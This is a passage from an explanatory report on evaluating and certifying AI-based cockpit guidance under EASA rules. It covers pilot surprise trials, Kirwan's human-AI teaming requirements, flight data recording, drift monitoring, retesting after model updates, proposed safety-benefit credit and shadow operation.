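Researchers can reduce this problem by telling pilots that the study concerns something else, such as radio workload, and giving them a long run of normal approaches before one silent error. The pilots have to consent in advance to some deception and should learn the real purpose afterwards. Only the first error is a true surprise, so researchers should analyze any later errors separately.

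An airline could place a single error in its pilots' regular simulator sessions. An airline with 2,000 pilots would test 1,000 two-person crews, enough to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.3% if none failed. But pilots talk to each other, and after a few weeks many would know about the error. Researchers would need to vary it and ask each crew afterwards whether they had expected it.

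### Kirwan's requirements for human-AI teaming

Designers can find some problems before they bring in pilots. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, by Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, lists 165 requirements for this purpose, phrased as questions that a design team has to answer with evidence. EASA's guidance shares 51 of them. Kirwan's figures for the individual categories add up to 167 rather than 165.

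| Area | Requirements | Example for the runway system |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do airline pilots help shape the design? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Can the pilot take over safely if guidance stops unexpectedly? |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the pilot tell which runway the system has selected? |
| Communication | 21 | Can the pilot correct a misheard runway number? |
| Teamworking | 11 | Do both pilots know who checks the outline? |
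| Errors and failure management | 13 | Can the pilot detect and correct wrong guidance? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | Have pilots practised with wrong guidance? |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Will pilots accept the system and its recordings? |

"Sense-making" covers shared situation awareness, trustworthy information, explanations and abnormal events. The last two areas go beyond what aircraft regulators usually examine because Kirwan also wanted to cover staffing, well-being and other factors that affect whether people use a system properly.

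Kirwan tried the list on three prototypes, including FOCUS, the cockpit assistant for startled pilots. FOCUS detects startle from the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It highlights an instrument only when eye tracking shows that the pilot is not looking where the emergency procedure requires.

Reviews with the design team typically took a day for each prototype. The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues, including how the display shows whether the assistant is on, whether its prompts interfere with other alerts, and how the pilot keeps an overview of the emergency while following them. The team could not yet answer many of the questions about training and the organisation because the design was still at an early stage.

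The trial shows that the list helps a design team find things to change or test. It didn't compare the team with one using only EASA's guidance, so it doesn't show how many of the 27 issues the longer list added. Airline pilots also used FOCUS in two simulations of a lightning strike. Kirwan reports that it helped startled pilots quickly regain awareness and control, but gives no response times, error rates or number of pilots. The claim therefore needs a separate test of pilots and FOCUS together, including cases where FOCUS highlights the wrong instrument.

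Kirwan writes that hazard analysts lack a good account of how AI systems fail and knowledge of how people fail when they work with them. He suggests simulations that last months rather than days. These would be expensive, but they would give habits such as complacency time to develop, which a single afternoon in a simulator does not.

### Recording what the system and the pilot do

Tests before approval cover a small sample of the conditions an aircraft will meet, so evidence has to accumulate in service. Under objective EXP-09 in Issue 02, EASA asks applicants to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after a flight, how the system behaved and interacted with the operator. For the runway system, this means recording the network's outputs, the monitors' results, what the display showed, what the pilots did and which version of the network was installed, with all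 timestamps taken from the same clock. Without a record of the display, an investigator could not tell whether a pilot ignored a warning or never received one.

Images take up more space. At 1 megabyte per image and ten images a second, an 80-second approach produces 800 megabytes. To save space, the aircraft could keep images from when a monitor raises a flag. It should also keep complete recordings from a random sample of approaches, because engineers would otherwise have no images of the errors that every monitor missed.

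Once the aircraft has landed, engineers know which runway it was approaching and can reconstruct its path from satellite data. From this they can also calculate the network's error at each point on the approach, including errors that nobody noticed at the time.

Pilots may fear that others will use the recordings against them. Kirwan describes a double bind in which a court, after an accident, could ask a pilot why they followed the system's bad advice or why they rejected its good advice. European law protects people who report honest mistakes, but pilots who distrust how the recordings will be used may still stop using the system or stop reporting problems with it. Airlines should agree with pilots in advance on who may see the recordings and for what purpose.

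### Spotting drift

Drift is a gradual change that makes test results outdated. Airports repaint markings, lenses wear and airlines add destinations, so a system's camera images become less like the test images. EASA advises authorities to ask applicants how they will detect such changes after a system enters service.

Suppose an airline group flies 1,000 camera-guided approaches a day, and the camera and satellite positions disagree on 1 in 200. That gives about 35 disagreements a week, with random variation of about √35, or 6. If engineers investigate any week with more than 53 disagreements, which is three times that variation above normal, they will almost always catch a doubling to 70 within a week.

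A problem at one airport is much harder to detect. An airport with 20 of these approaches a week would normally have one disagreement every ten weeks. If the rate doubled to one every five weeks, months could pass before anyone was sure of the change. Engineers therefore need to watch groups of similar airports as well as the whole fleet, and accept some false alarms from the smaller groups.

Pilots' behaviour can drift too. If they override the guidance less often each month, the network may have improved, or the pilots may have stopped checking it. Engineers can use the recordings to tell which, by finding the approaches on which the guidance was wrong and calculating what share of those errors the crews caught. If that share falls while the network's error rate stays the same, the airline has a training or display problem that retraining the network will not fix.

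### Retesting after an update

Retraining can make the network more accurate but worsen pilots' performance with it, because pilots learn where a system is reliable and check it less there. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate update can reduce the joint performance of people and AI if it makes errors in cases the old version handled well.

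Before an update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded approaches. Suppose the old version was wrong on 100 of 100,000 approaches and the new one is wrong on only 60, but the old version got 40 of those 60 right. Pilots have had no chance to learn about those 40 errors. If these errors are of a familiar kind, such as confusion between parallel runways, a small trial may be enough. If the new version sometimes chooses a road instead of a runway, which the old one never did, the manufacturer should repeat the surprise trial with that error.

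Repeating the whole evaluation for every update would discourage manufacturers from fixing known faults, but skipping it would mean that the claim about pilots was based on tests of a network no longer in use. Airlines should also avoid running two versions in the same fleet for long, because pilots who change aircraft would bring habits learned on the other version.

### Credit for a net safety benefit

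Safety assessments normally count the harm a system could do but not the accidents it might prevent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post about EASA's Proposed Issue 03, the agency wants to let an EASA board lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take the level below a set minimum. EASA did not mention the idea in its announcement of the document.

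The argument for it is that strict requirements can keep a useful system out of aircraft. Suppose that crews without camera guidance line up with a taxiway on 2 approaches per million. If the guidance prevents 80% of these mistakes and causes 0.1 new ones per million, the total falls to 0.5 per million. Passengers lose that protection if the cost of a higher assurance level stops airlines from buying the system. The FAA already has a simpler approval route for some optional safety equipment on small aircraft.

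The benefit would be hard to prove because mistakes are so rare. At these rates, there would be about 10 mistakes in 5 million approaches without the guidance and 2 or 3 in 5 million with it. An airline group flying 1,000 approaches a day would need 27 years to complete all 10 million. Applicants would therefore have to rely on less serious events, such as late corrections towards the right runway, and show that these predict accidents.

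The calculation also depends on the level of assurance, which the credit would reduce. In the example, the guidance helps because it misleads crews only 0.1 times per million approaches. With less rigorous development, that figure would be less certain, and if the true rate were 2 per million, the guidance would do more harm than good. Pilots might also check less because they trust the guidance, leaving more errors uncaught.

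A one-step reduction could matter more for learned components than for other software, because EASA's current guidance excludes learned components from items at level B and above. If the final rules allowed a reduction from B to C for hazardous failures, developers could use neural networks in some functions where they are now excluded.

EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but it also recognised that some applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit. These positions are compatible only if the benefit is real and EASA judges safety by total risk. Giving applicants credit for a safety benefit is easiest to defend when the system is a display that adds information while the pilot flies with other instruments. Applicants should have to measure the benefit with pilots using the system, because a calculation from the network's accuracy alone would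 ignore how pilots' use of the system can cancel the benefit.

### Shadow operation

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes a proposal to let systems gather real-world data in "shadow operations". In the runway example, the camera and network would run on ordinary flights without steering the aircraft or showing anything to the pilots. After each landing, engineers would compare the network's output with the actual runway.

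Shadow operation exposes the network to real weather, lenses and airports at little risk. At 1,000 approaches a day, an airline group could collect 30,000 in a month. If none contained a dangerous error, and the approaches were independent and typical of later use, the rate of such errors would be below 1 in 10,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take more than eight years. Shadow operation would also give a realistic count of the monitors' false alarms.

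Shadow operation, in which pilots never see the system's output, provides no evidence about how they would oversee the system. It also cannot show how errors build up when the autopilot follows the system's guidance. A slightly wrong output would then move the aircraft, which would change the next image and perhaps increase the next error. In shadow operation, the pilot or the conventional autopilot keeps the aircraft on the correct path, so the camera receives unusually good views.

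Shadow operation is most useful for finding errors to use in the joint evaluation. Engineers can reproduce those errors in the simulator and test whether crews catch them. This deals with both weaknesses, because the crews can see the guidance and the simulated aircraft responds to it.

### Approvals so far

EASA's first approval of a learned component has taken longer than expected. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that the agency had a framework for certifying a Level 1 system in 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first applications might be runway overrun alerting and then traffic detection. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* gave early 2026 as a possible date for traffic detection, with continuous safety assessment once in service. In September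 2026, AVweb described cockpit systems that developers were demonstrating at EASA's conference, but none that had been approved.

None of these reports records a completed approval, so we can only predict the human role in the first approved system. An overrun alerting system warns the crew when the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, and a traffic detection system points out other aircraft. If they only inform the crew, both belong at Level 1, where the pilot decides what to do and flies the aircraft.

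In 2023, machine-learning programs flew a modified US Air Force F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights while safety pilots on board stood ready to take over. Those pilots were specialists who knew they were supervising an experiment, whereas an airline system has to work with ordinary crews, including those who have stopped expecting it to fail.
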